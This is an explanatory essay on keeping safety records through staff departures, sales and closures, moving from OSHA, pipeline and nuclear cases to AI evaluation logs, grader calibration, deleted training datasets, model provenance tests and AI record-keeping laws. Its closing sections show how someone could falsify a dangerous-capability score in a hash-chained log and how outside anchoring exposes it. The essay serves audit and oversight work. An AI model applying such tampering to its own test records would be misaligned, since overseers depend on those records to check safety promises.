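A new baseline would hide earlier damage. Suppose a worker's hearing threshold, the quietest sound she can detect, was 10 decibels when she started and 25 decibels when a new contractor took over. If the new contractor makes 25 her baseline and her threshold later rises to 32, her file will show a loss of 7 decibels instead of 22. The rules generally allow a new baseline only for a persistent loss of more than 10 decibels or a significant improvement.

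OSHA (2017) told NASA that the new contractors were successors, even without buying the previous contractor's business, because they used the same facilities and equipment and employed the same people to do the same work. They could not set new baselines just because they had won the contract. If the previous contractor refused to hand over its records, the new one should make every attempt to get them and document the correspondence. It could also complain to OSHA. A new contractor must also keep the old one's injury records for the site, but it doesn't have to update or correct them.

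NASA had a simpler solution for the records it kept itself. If the site's owner does all the required monitoring and keeps all the records, contractors have nothing to transfer when the contract changes. This would also suit a plant where the inspection firms change but the owner stays.

OSHA (2023) applied similar reasoning to a company that was spinning off a division as a separate public company. It said the new company was a successor because it was taking over the assets and continuing the same operations with the same staff, so it had to keep those employees' records. This helps with asset sales, where a contract might otherwise leave old files with the seller. OSHA puts the duty on whoever controls the workers from day to day, whatever the contract says. However, these letters only interpret existing rules, and different facts could lead to a different answer.

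### Thirty years of records that nobody used

An older version of OSHA's rule, quoted in a letter from OSHA (2008), required an employer closing without a successor to send its records to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research institute, if a specific standard called for it. Otherwise, the employer had to notify NIOSH at least three months before disposing of the records. Some standards also required transfers when the retention period expired or a worker left.

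OSHA deleted these requirements in 2011. According to OSHA's *Standards Improvement Project* (2011), NIOSH had testified that the original hope of a valuable research resource was somewhat naive and that, after 30 years' experience, the costs could not be justified given the "complete lack of scientific utility of the records". OSHA received no comments opposing the deletion.

This testimony is strong evidence against sending records to an institution that has no use for them, because NIOSH was describing its own experience and had no obvious reason to belittle its archive. It is much weaker evidence against keeping the records at all, because NIOSH was judging their value for research, not how often they helped individual workers. A scientist needs exposure data in a consistent form for thousands of people, but a retired welder with lung disease may need only his own file.

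Under the current rule, an employer with no successor must tell its affected current employees about their rights of access at least three months before it closes. It doesn't have to notify former employees, and the rule no longer names anyone to keep the files after the closure. A worker who wants her records would be wise to ask for a copy before the company closes.

### The life of the equipment or a fixed number of years

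Operators of steel gas transmission pipelines installed after 1 July 2020 must collect or make records of the pipe's strength, diameter, wall thickness, seam type and chemical composition, and keep them for the life of the pipeline (FindLaw, *Records*). Keeping records for the pipeline's life fits the risk better than a fixed period. Under a ten-year rule, PG&E could have thrown away its 1956 construction file for Line 132 in 1966, 44 years before the pipe burst. Even a 30-year rule would have let PG&E throw the file away 24 years before the burst.

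When a retention period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Under REACH, a company that sells a chemical from 1990 to 2030 must keep its information on the chemical until at least 2040, because the ten years run from the last supply or use. The FDA's two years can begin when a drug is approved, before most of its patients have taken it. If the period starts when a product or piece of equipment goes out of use, the company in effect keeps the records for the item's whole life, plus some time for harm that appears late.

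Operators of older pipelines must keep these material records for the life of the pipeline, but only if they still have them. An operator without the records needed to establish a pressure limit may have to confirm the limit by other means. The exception for missing records is reasonable, since operators can't keep a mill report they have already lost, but it makes the duty hard to enforce. An inspector can't easily prove that an operator threw away a report unless an index lists it.

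The section on older pipe puts the duty to keep records on operators that have them, and does not mention sales. If a line is sold and the seller keeps the files, the section, read literally, might leave nobody responsible for them, because the seller no longer operates the line and the buyer doesn't have the files. Other rules or the sale contract may fill this gap, but a duty to keep records for the life of the line would be safer if the seller also had to hand them over.

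### Choosing between the four designs

| Design | Who must act | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent withheld | The seller, before the regulator approves | Planned sale of a licensed site | The regulator may see only a promise |
| Duty on the seller | The seller, at the time of sale | Equipment that a buyer can refuse | A bankrupt seller may not comply |
| Named holder | The closing company or its liquidator | Closure of a laboratory or supplier | The holder may not need the records, or may dislike what they show |
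| Retention for life | The current operator | Equipment that lasts for decades | It can't restore records that are already lost |

An owner of long-lived equipment would want all four safeguards, because each covers a different way of losing a file. A rule to keep records for the equipment's life would stop a clerk from shredding the film of weld 14 while the tank is still in use. If the owner sold the plant, a regulator could withhold consent until the seller had handed over the film, and the buyer could claim it from the seller if the regulator didn't notice it was missing. A named holder would matter most for the workshop's calibration records, since the workshop is more likely to close than the plant.

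If a regulator could have only one of them, withholding consent seems the best choice for a dangerous site that is being sold, because it takes effect before the seller is paid. But it takes more time and work than the others. The NRC must allow 30 days for public comment before it decides on a specific licence, and somebody has to review every application. That would be hard to justify for every small aircraft sale.

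These duties concern who has the records, but a new owner can hold them for years without reporting what they contain, as happened at Creusot Forge. A regulator that already reviews a sale could ask the buyer to trace a small random sample of safety claims back to the original tests. This would show whether the records are both present and usable.

### When the engineer of record changes

A tailings dam holds back the waste left after a mine processes its ore. Crews often raise the dam in stages over decades, so its strength depends on how earlier crews built it and with what materials. The engineer of record is the firm or person responsible for confirming that the dam's design and construction are sound.

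The Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management (2020) followed the 2019 collapse of a dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, which killed about 270 people. Under the standard, a company that needs to change its engineer of record must make a detailed plan to transfer fully the data, information, knowledge and experience of the construction procedures and materials. This goes further than the NRC's guidance, which focuses on whether the new person is qualified.

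Suppose the outgoing engineer knows that a crew moved a drain in 1998 because the ground was softer than the drawings showed. If the drawings record only the drain's new position, the new engineer won't know to worry about the soft ground. The two engineers could walk the dam together, go through the odd instrument readings, and write down why earlier engineers departed from the design.

The standard leaves much of the method to the company, so a poor plan could consist of only a folder of files and one meeting. It is also an industry standard rather than a law, although companies can commit to it and regulators can adopt it. A handover plan is little use if the engineer dies suddenly or leaves after a dispute. The company can reduce that risk by having the engineer record the reasons for unusual decisions as the work goes on.

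### Assessing a staffing change before it happens

British nuclear sites must consider the safety effects of staffing changes in advance. Licence Condition 36, a standard condition that the regulator, ONR, attaches to nuclear site licences, requires the operator to control any change to its organisation or resources that may affect safety. The operator must classify changes by their importance to safety and document why a proposed change is safe.

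For example, a site might want to abolish its archivist's job and give the work to a busy maintenance team. Managers would first have to ask who would index new records, who could find the old ones, and whether the team had time. They might then keep the archivist for another six months or drop the plan. The British condition would have required someone at Boeing to write down why the factory could manage without experienced door workers, though it would not have supplied those workers.

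A resignation is harder to control, because nobody proposes it in advance and the operator may have only a few weeks' notice. British operators therefore also maintain a baseline of the posts and skills that a site needs to run safely. This baseline helps managers see which jobs depend on one person before that person resigns.

Even a good baseline can mislead managers if they count only filled posts. When an inspector who filed radiographs by job number retires, her replacement fills the post on his first morning, but he can't yet find the film of weld 14. Managers should treat the post as covered only when he can find the film without phoning her.

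## Which AI records have been lost, and can they be rebuilt?

Suppose an AI developer runs a dangerous-capability test, which measures how much a model could help someone do something like make a biological weapon. The company has promised to add stronger safeguards if a model solves 40 per cent of the 500 tasks, and it reports that its new model solved 30 per cent. A year later, a regulator asks for the evidence. The engineer who ran the test has left, and her replacement can find only a slide with the score on it.

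### What an outsider needs to check the score

The slide is like an index entry for weld 14 without the film. To check the score, the regulator needs the *evaluation log*, which records the model version, prompts, settings, outputs and scores from the test run. The regulator also needs records that link the log to one particular model and to the company's decision.

| Record | What an outsider can't tell without it |
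|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint tested | Whether the company released the model it tested |
| Training data and settings | Whether the model had already seen the answers |
| Prompts and test settings | Whether clearer instructions would have raised the score |
| Tools | Whether the model could search the web or run code |
| Number of attempts | Whether it had one try at each task or ten |
| Outputs | Whether it couldn't answer or refused to |
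| Grader model and version | Whether the scoring was accurate |
| Exclusions | Whether somebody left out tasks that the model had solved |
| Sign-off | Who accepted the result, and on what conditions |

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an AI model's parameters, the numbers it learns, at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints. If a company keeps training a model after testing it, the released model may have the same name but different parameters from the one tested.

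The number of attempts can greatly change a score. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9^10). Outputs matter because they distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Both count as failures, but users may later find a way around the refusals. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some developers report results only for models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

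STREAM is a checklist for public reports of chemical and biological tests, prepared in consultation with 23 experts. It covers most of the items in the table, including the exact model version, the number of runs and the grader. It also includes details of how the developer built the test, because different versions of a test can share a name. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a biology test called ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, so readers can't directly compare scores from the two versions.

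But STREAM covers only what a company publishes, so a company could publish an excellent report and then delete the outputs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting scheme, has fields for logs of each run, differences between runs, and how outsiders can get the outputs.

Records of sign-off are easy to lose because sign-off often happens outside the test software. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) say in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that in many current deployments the relevant information is scattered across experiment trackers, software logs, configuration files and email threads. They want companies to record approvals and waivers in the same audit trail as the technical data. A waiver might let a team release a model before it has finished a required test.

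*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists staff interviews among the sources an auditor could use, along with incident records, test results and logs. An engineer who has left the company might remember why she excluded 12 tasks from a test, but probably not which tasks they were.

### A grader model needs calibration

A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but marking a written plan for a laboratory procedure takes judgement. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often give such answers to a grader model. The grader is then a measuring instrument, like the valve factory's gauge.

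Suppose the grader accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and, mistakenly, 10 per cent of wrong ones. If the true share of correct answers is t, the reported score is

0.95t + 0.10(1 − t)

A reported score of 30 per cent then means the model really solved about 23.5 per cent of the tasks. If the company switches to a more lenient version of the grader, which accepts 18 per cent of wrong answers, the same answers will score about 36 per cent although the model hasn't changed.

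To estimate these error rates, the company can have experts mark a sample of answers and check the grader's marks against theirs, treating the experts' marks as correct. If the experts judge 200 answers wrong and the grader has accepted 20 of them, the estimated rate of wrongly accepted answers is 10 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The model's true score could be between about 20 and 27 per cent, even if the other error rate is known exactly.

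Experts are a less reliable standard than a steel test block because they disagree with each other. STREAM therefore calls for developers to report how much graders agree when people do the grading, and whether they compared an automatic grader with people or with other graders. A grader's accuracy can also depend on what it is grading. If it favours long answers, calibrating it on a model that writes briefly gives only weak evidence of how accurately it will grade one that writes at length.

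The equivalent of an as-found reading is a check of the old grader before the company replaces it. The company could run the old and new graders on the same stored answers and keep both sets of scores. If it forgets and the old grader is no longer available, it can still ask experts to mark the stored answers and compare their marks with the old grader's scores, as long as somebody kept both the answers and the scores. The valve factory had no such remedy once its parts had gone to customers.

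### Neptune and Humanloop

Some companies keep these records on another company's servers. An *experiment tracker* is software that records the settings, files and results of each training run so that researchers can compare runs. On 3 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had agreed to buy Neptune, which sold an experiment tracker and had already been working with OpenAI on tools for comparing thousands of runs.

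Neptune (2025) gave customers of its hosted service about three months to export their data and move to another tracker before the service closed on 6 March 2026. According to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, the company then deleted everything left on it, including runs, models, metrics, logs, uploaded files and reports, with no means of recovery.

Neptune had also promised not to pass customers' content to OpenAI. That kept their research from a competitor, but it means a customer who missed the deadline can't get a copy from the buyer. Customers who ran Neptune on their own machines had until 8 March to download the software's installation files, which Neptune then planned to delete. A customer who missed that date could still have its database but later be unable to reinstall the program that reads it.

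Neptune supplied an export tool and added instructions throughout the three months. It did not document how users of its older version could export the model registry, a list of a team's models and their versions, until 11 February. A team that exported its data before then may not have gone back for the registry. An audit trail can break even if the team exported everything. If a safety report cites a run by its web address on Neptune, the link is now dead, and a reader needs a list that matches old addresses to the exported files.

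Humanloop ran a platform on which companies managed and tested their AI applications. On 13 August, Humanloop (2025) announced that the platform would close 26 days later, on 8 September, and that all data would then be permanently inaccessible. According to a customer notice quoted in a forum post, *Tell HN*, Humanloop would remove the data from its servers and backups soon afterwards.

Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, reports that Anthropic hired Humanloop's three founders and several of its engineers and researchers but did not acquire the company's assets or intellectual property. Humanloop called the deal an acquisition. A rule requiring a successor to keep the records might not cover a deal like this, because the staff moved and the business closed.

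Neptune and Humanloop left customers to collect their own records, whereas a drug-testing laboratory that goes out of business must send its archive to the customer. A customer whose account was in a former employee's name might not have seen the notice in time to collect its records.

Neither company has published how many customers failed to export their data, and no safety test is known to have lost its evidence in either closure. Customers who exported everything may have lost only time.

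### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

The best-documented deletion of training records came to light in a copyright case. In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). OpenAI used the books to make two datasets, "books1" and "books2", trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted both datasets in mid-2022, according to *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), a ruling by the federal judge hearing the case.

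Business Insider reported that the datasets contained 67 billion tokens, roughly 50 billion words, and made up 16 per cent of GPT-3's training data. It also reported that the two researchers who created them no longer worked at OpenAI.

Authors sued OpenAI in 2023 and asked for the datasets. In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers replied that they had not yet located copies, according to a letter quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The lawyers wrote that they were also gathering information about what the datasets had contained, in case they needed to provide a reconstructed substitute.

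OpenAI didn't need it, because the company later recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors. The two sides disagree about whether these are complete. OpenAI (2025) told the court in a letter on 29 August 2025 that it had recovered the datasets used for GPT-3, and that the GPT-3.5 data were a subset of them. The authors' lawyers say in *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection* (2025) that OpenAI had many versions and trained GPT-3.5 on a separate one.

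Both statements could be true, since a subset is also a different version. If OpenAI is right, the authors have every book used for GPT-3.5, but they would still need a list or a rule to identify those books among the recovered ones. The ten films of ten welds posed the same problem without the map.

One of the original downloads is still missing. OpenAI said in the August letter that the evidence so far suggested one employee's raw files were either not kept at the time or not moved to the company's new storage system. If so, this was an ordinary loss, like those that happen when a plant changes databases.

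The parties dispute why OpenAI deleted the two datasets. OpenAI's lawyers first wrote that the company had deleted them "due to their non-use". OpenAI later withdrew that wording and said its reasons were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. The authors allege that the datasets were still in use and that OpenAI deleted them to hide piracy. They also say these are the only training datasets OpenAI has reported deleting.

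In November 2025, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had given up its privilege over its reasons for deleting the data. Stein overturned that ruling in February 2026. He also upheld the magistrate's finding that the authors had not shown probable cause that the legal advice was meant to further or conceal a crime. The advice remains confidential, so the public record doesn't establish why OpenAI deleted the data.

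The creators' departure doesn't explain the deletion either. OpenAI says different employees removed the datasets, after it had consulted lawyers. In a December 2025 brief, OpenAI (2025) stressed that the deletion happened a full year before anyone sued it over training on books. The departures may have made it harder to tell the versions apart, but the court papers don't establish that.

The case also led to a dispute over ChatGPT's output logs, which contain its answers to users. Wang (2025) noted in *Order* that the court had first discussed OpenAI's deletion of some of these logs in January 2025. In July 2026, newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence, and OpenAI called the allegations false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In September, the parties asked Stein to decide the main copyright questions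 without a trial. He had not yet ruled in November, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

None of these filings says that OpenAI lost the results of a safety test. Training data matter to such a test mainly because they may include the test questions or the knowledge being tested. Someone who wanted to check GPT-3's training data for either could now search the recovered datasets, but only if OpenAI or the court gave them access.

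### Running the test again

The company with only a slide could try to repeat its test. It has one big advantage over the owner of a sealed tank, because it can copy a stored checkpoint exactly and test the copy thousands of times without damaging the original. A checkpoint also stays the same unless somebody alters the file or the storage fails, whereas steel corrodes and cracks in service.

The rest of the test is harder to preserve. The grader may have been a model that ran on a provider's computers, and the provider can withdraw it. The web pages the tested model searched will have changed, and a new version of the test software may handle errors differently.

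Evaluation software alone can change a model's test score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. The test has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. Batzner and colleagues have built a shared format and public database for test results, which had entries for 22,235 models by May 2026. The database keeps both LLaMA scores, and the format can record the software details that explain the gap. Contributors can also attach the answer to every question, but this is optional.

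*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how quickly rerunning an evaluation can become impossible. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar asked hosted models to identify the structure of written instructions, a task unrelated to safety. By 17 August, the provider had retired 10 of the 15 models named in the study, including four of the eight in the main results.

These were open models, so anyone with a copy of the parameters could still run them elsewhere. But Sarkar could not prove which parameters the provider had used under each name, so a new run might not test the same model.

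He could still check much of the study because he had saved 293 raw outputs. They revealed a problem with his analysis that nobody could have found from the final table alone. He had measured some models more than once and needed a rule for combining the results. Two reasonable rules gave different figures for four of the eight models, and the share of perfectly repeatable results was 27.6 per cent under one rule and 20.5 per cent under the other.

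In another part of the study, a DeepSeek model produced no successful answers in 27 logged attempts. An earlier version of the study described DeepSeek's models as inaccessible. Sarkar now thinks the most likely cause was his own software, which timed out after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. He can't confirm this because the provider has retired the model. The same mistake in a dangerous-capability test could make a slow but capable model look harmless.

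### Why did the score go up?

Suppose the company finds the old checkpoint, replaces the retired grader and runs the 500 tasks again. This time the model scores 36 per cent instead of 30.

The standard error of a score, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of tasks. It is 2.05 percentage points for the first run and 2.15 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.15²), or about 2.97 points, so a 6-point gap is about two standard errors. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 per cent of the time.

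That result is suspicious but hard to act on, because the company can't rule out chance and, if something did change, the two scores don't show what. The rerun also matters for the company's promise, because the 95 per cent range for the first score, about 26 to 34 per cent, is comfortably below the 40 per cent threshold, while the range for the second, about 32 to 40 per cent, roughly reaches it.

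The calculation also treats the two runs as if they used different tasks. Since they used the same 500, a log of each task would allow a better comparison. The useful figures are the number of tasks the model newly solved, g, and the number it solved before but not now, l. The gap in standard errors is then

(g − l)/√(g + l)

If a model's score rises from 150 tasks to 180, it may have gained 40 tasks and lost 10, or gained 130 and lost 100. The two totals alone don't show which happened. In the first case, the result is 30/√50, or 4.2 standard errors, and chance is a very poor explanation. In the second, it is 30/√230, or 2.0 standard errors, and the model may simply be inconsistent.

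The logs could also help to identify the cause:

| What the two logs show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Similar answers with different scores | The new grader is more lenient |
| Tasks that timed out before now finish | The software or its time limit changed |
| Gains only on tasks that need a web search | The search tool or the web pages changed |
| Many gains and almost as many losses | The model's answers vary by chance |

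If the old outputs survive, the company can test the first explanation by giving them to the new grader. If they now score about 36 per cent, the grader accounts for the change, and the company can have experts mark a sample to find out which grader was more accurate. Without the old outputs, it would be sensible to use the higher score until there is better evidence, much as a pipeline operator assumes weak steel.

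A rerun measures something slightly different from the original test, because better tools and prompts may let an old model do things it couldn't do when the company released it. The new score is more useful for deciding how to protect that model today, but the regulator needs the old log to decide whether the company kept its promise a year ago.

### Can anyone be sure it is the same model?

A regulator or customer usually can't see a developer's checkpoints and has to rely on the model's name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) considers whether someone can rely on a certificate that an auditor issued for a model earlier. The certificate still applies if the name refers to the same system; otherwise, the system needs a new test. The same problem arises when another provider hosts a copy of the model, because the provider's settings and software may differ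 from those in the original test.

Some developers have said they will keep old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of every model it releases publicly, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a much weaker commitment when the company retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. He wrote in a friendly social media post that OpenAI would keep the model's parameters on a special hard drive for historians.

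Anthropic's promise makes a rerun possible, but it doesn't cover the graders, tools and logs that the rerun would need. It also doesn't cover every checkpoint saved during training, and an early one could matter if the company ran a safety test before training was complete. The promise is for the lifetime of the company, so it gives no assurance about what a liquidator would do with the files.

### Reading a model's history from the model

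If a developer has lost its training records but still has the model, it can try to work out where the model came from. For example, a company might have 50 checkpoints with unhelpful names and want to know which descend from a base model it tested in 2024.

Researchers with access to two models' parameters can often tell whether the models share an origin. Developers normally start training from random numbers, and models with different starting numbers end up with different parameters, even if they learned from similar data. Further training of an existing model usually leaves much of the original pattern in its parameters. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used these patterns to compare all 210 pairs among 21 public models, and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. A match doesn't by itself show which of the two models came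 first.

An outsider who can only send questions to a model has to compare its answers with those of other models to work out which one it was derived from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested this approach on more than 600 fairly small models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They correctly identified 80 to 90 per cent of the models derived from a given parent, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models they flagged were derived from that parent.

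Results would be worse in a search where few of the candidates are related. Suppose a test finds 85 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 7 per cent of unrelated ones. If 50 out of 1,000 candidates are derived, the test will correctly flag about 43 and wrongly flag about 67, so only 39 per cent of the flagged models will be derived. A flag could guide a search for better evidence, but would be weak evidence by itself.

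A developer that kept good training records can do much better at identifying models descended from its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on a model's tendency to retain text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If how well a suspect model retains the developer's training text follows the order in which the developer shuffled it, the suspect probably descends from the developer's model. In tests on more than 40 descendants of known models, the chance of seeing such a strong match by coincidence was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. The method won't help a developer that has lost the original order of its data.

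It is much harder to find out whether a model was trained on one particular document. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that existing methods barely beat random guessing in most settings. Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a stronger method that takes far more computing because it involves training many comparison models. Given one document from the training data and one from outside it, this method would still correctly identify the training document less than 70 per cent of the time in realistic conditions. A company that has lost its list of training data therefore can't reliably use these methods to show that its model was not trained on a particular test question.

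Testing a model for signs that it was trained on particular text may work better with a large group of documents, because weak evidence from each one adds up. If a model assigns much higher probability to the exact wording of 500 test questions than to 500 careful paraphrases, it was probably trained on many of those questions. Finding no such difference is less informative, since the model may have been trained on the questions without memorising their wording.

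*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of its training data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can repeat the training between two checkpoints and see whether this produces nearly the same parameters. The verifier can also use much less computing power to check whether each checkpoint fits the data it was supposedly just trained on better than it fits other data.

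In experiments, these checks caught every attack known from earlier research, though a new attack could get past them. If a developer lied about one of 100 training stages and the verifier repeated ten at random, that check alone would miss the lie 90 per cent of the time. The memory check takes less computing and can cover all 100 stages, but it needs the data and checkpoints for each one. A developer that has kept only the final model can't supply them.

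## What would carry AI records through departures and sales?

A company that loses the evaluation log behind a published score can try to rerun the test, but keeping the log is cheaper and more reliable. The EU, California and New York have begun to require AI developers to keep some records. Few of these rules mention a sale, and the EU's main rule does not apply yet.

### Ten years in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Article 18 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name, to keep certain records available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. These are the technical documentation, the papers describing the provider's quality system, records of any changes that an outside assessor approved,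 the assessor's decisions, and the provider's declaration that the system complies (official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*).

An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law's preamble on EUR-Lex, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a developer could keep selling an unchanged hiring tool for years without any duty under Article 18.

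Article 18 requires each member state to decide how the documents will stay available for the rest of the ten years if a provider on its territory goes bankrupt or stops operating. One country might give them to the liquidator and another to a public archive. The article doesn't specify who pays for storage. The amending law lets small and medium-sized companies supply simplified technical documentation, so the companies most likely to fail may leave the least detailed records.

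The European Commission's *Article 12* also requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of Article 19, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same requirement for organisations that use the system. These logs show what the system did in use, such as which applicants it rejected, not how it performed in safety tests. If an applicant complains after eight months, the employer may have lawfully deleted the log, although the provider must still keep the documents describing how the system was meant to work.

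Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, can choose to sign an EU code of practice. Signatories agree to keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This is the EU provision most likely to cover a dangerous-capability test, though a detailed record need not include every answer the model gave.

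Under the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories also keep old versions of each model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have started the ten years when the developer withdrew the model. For a model on sale from 2026 to 2028, the change moves the end date only from 2038 to 2036. But if customers are still using a model after 12 years, the developer may already have deleted the early documents. Read literally, the rule also requires a developer that replaces a document in year nine to keep the old version for only one more year.

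The code requires signatories to protect this documentation from "unintended alterations". That wording covers clerical errors but not deliberate changes, such as those made to test results at Creusot Forge.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information about each new one, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law sets no retention period specifically for evaluation logs. It defines a developer as someone who has trained or started to train one of these models, so a company that buys only the finished model might not inherit the duty to keep the unredacted information.

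New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, was much closer to what a regulator needs to check an old test score. A large developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. If the developer sold all its rights in the model, the buyer would have taken over these duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The June text is still a good pattern for other legislatures, but it may not match what developers in New York must keep now.

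### What EU law does on a sale

In a share sale, the provider is still the same company, so its duties under the AI Act continue. The closest rule for an asset sale is Article 25, which makes a company the new provider if it puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system or substantially changes it. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and let it test the system.

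A buyer that rebrands a hiring tool seems to qualify for this help. But the seller then stops being the system's provider, and its ten-year duty to keep documents under Article 18 may end too. The documents the buyer needs to assess compliance could be a small part of the seller's archive, and it is unclear whether anyone would have to keep the rest.

The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess whether it has complied with the Act. The office can copy records during an inspection too. These powers cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that are part of very large online platforms. An order made before a sale closed could protect far more than Article 25 does, if officials heard about the sale in time and knew what to ask for.

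### A sale in bankruptcy

Suppose a US company runs an AI companion, a chatbot people talk to as they would to a friend. The company goes bankrupt while several families are suing it over harm to their children, and it sells the service at auction. Under the sale terms, the buyer gets the adult users' chats but not those of anyone under 18.

Those terms determine who gets the chats but not, by themselves, who gets the company's records of how it tested its models and changed its safeguards. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell assets, usually free of most earlier claims. As in other asset sales, the buyer gets only what the agreement lists. The buyer needs the safety records to run the service, and the families may need them as evidence.

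Leaving the minors' data out of the sale protects their privacy, but the same chats may be the best evidence of how the service treated children. Somebody has to preserve them for the courts without letting the buyer use them. A company that is closing down has little money for storage and will soon have no staff who can explain the files. A rule like Article 18 would probably not help, because a companion chatbot is unlikely to count as a high-risk system.

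### Safety cases need all their evidence

A developer that justifies its decisions with safety cases depends heavily on old records. Its argument for letting staff use a model may rest on tests of an early checkpoint. If the developer trains the model further before release, reviewers of the safety case need the original records to see which tests still apply.

A safety case can fail if even one important record is missing. Suppose it relies on 20 records, and each has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a sale. If the losses are independent, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. In a real sale, records would tend to be lost together, because a buyer often gets a whole database or none of it. The chances of receiving every record and of receiving almost none are therefore both higher than if the losses were independent.

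### How a tamper-evident log works

A *tamper-evident log* is built so that later changes or deletions can be detected. It relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second piece of data with the same hash. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

In this version of the earlier example, the company promised stronger safeguards if its model solved 40 per cent of 500 tasks, and the model solved 210, or 42 per cent. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters, though real ones often have 64.

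| Entry | What it records | Hash of the entry before | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer selects checkpoint 212 for testing | none | 7c90 |
| 2 | Model solves 210 of 500 tasks | 7c90 | e25b |
| 3 | Safety manager requires stronger safeguards | e25b | 41da |

A year later, somebody changes 210 to 150 so that the model appears to have stayed below the threshold. The hash of entry 2 is now, say, 9f06, but entry 3 still contains e25b. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see that the two don't match.

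The forger can hide this by recalculating entry 3 and every later entry. In Nakrani's (2026) tests of *AuditWeave*, a small program for keeping such logs, an ordinary processor recorded 100,000 entries at about 39 microseconds (millionths of a second) each. At that speed, a forger could rebuild the whole log in about four seconds.

The company therefore has to send the latest hash to somebody outside, such as an auditor, at regular intervals. If the auditor holds 41da and the rebuilt log has a different final hash, the mismatch exposes the forgery. The auditor needs to keep only a few characters and doesn't learn what the entries contain. A new entry can still be changed unnoticed until the next hash is sent, which could be up to a day if the company sends one daily.

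Ojewale and colleagues use the same kind of chain in their open-source prototype. When someone approves a release or waives a required test, the program prompts them for their name, the reason, the models it applies to and any conditions. This would help most when an employee leaves, because her replacement could read why she allowed an exception and when it was due to end. The company would still have to assign someone else to end it.

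A chain can also help companies that share responsibility for a model. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a developer give its customers a signed reference to an entry in the chain, together with the model version and a few other non-sensitive details. An auditor could later confirm that the customer's records refer to the right entry without seeing the developer's private data.

### What the log costs

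Ojewale and colleagues expect the extra work for computers and engineers to be modest but give no measurements. Nakrani measured about 22 microseconds per entry in a log of 10,000 entries, compared with 0.24 microseconds for a plain list. Checking a log of 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds. The program also detected all 2,000 random alterations he made to test logs, as the mathematics predicts.

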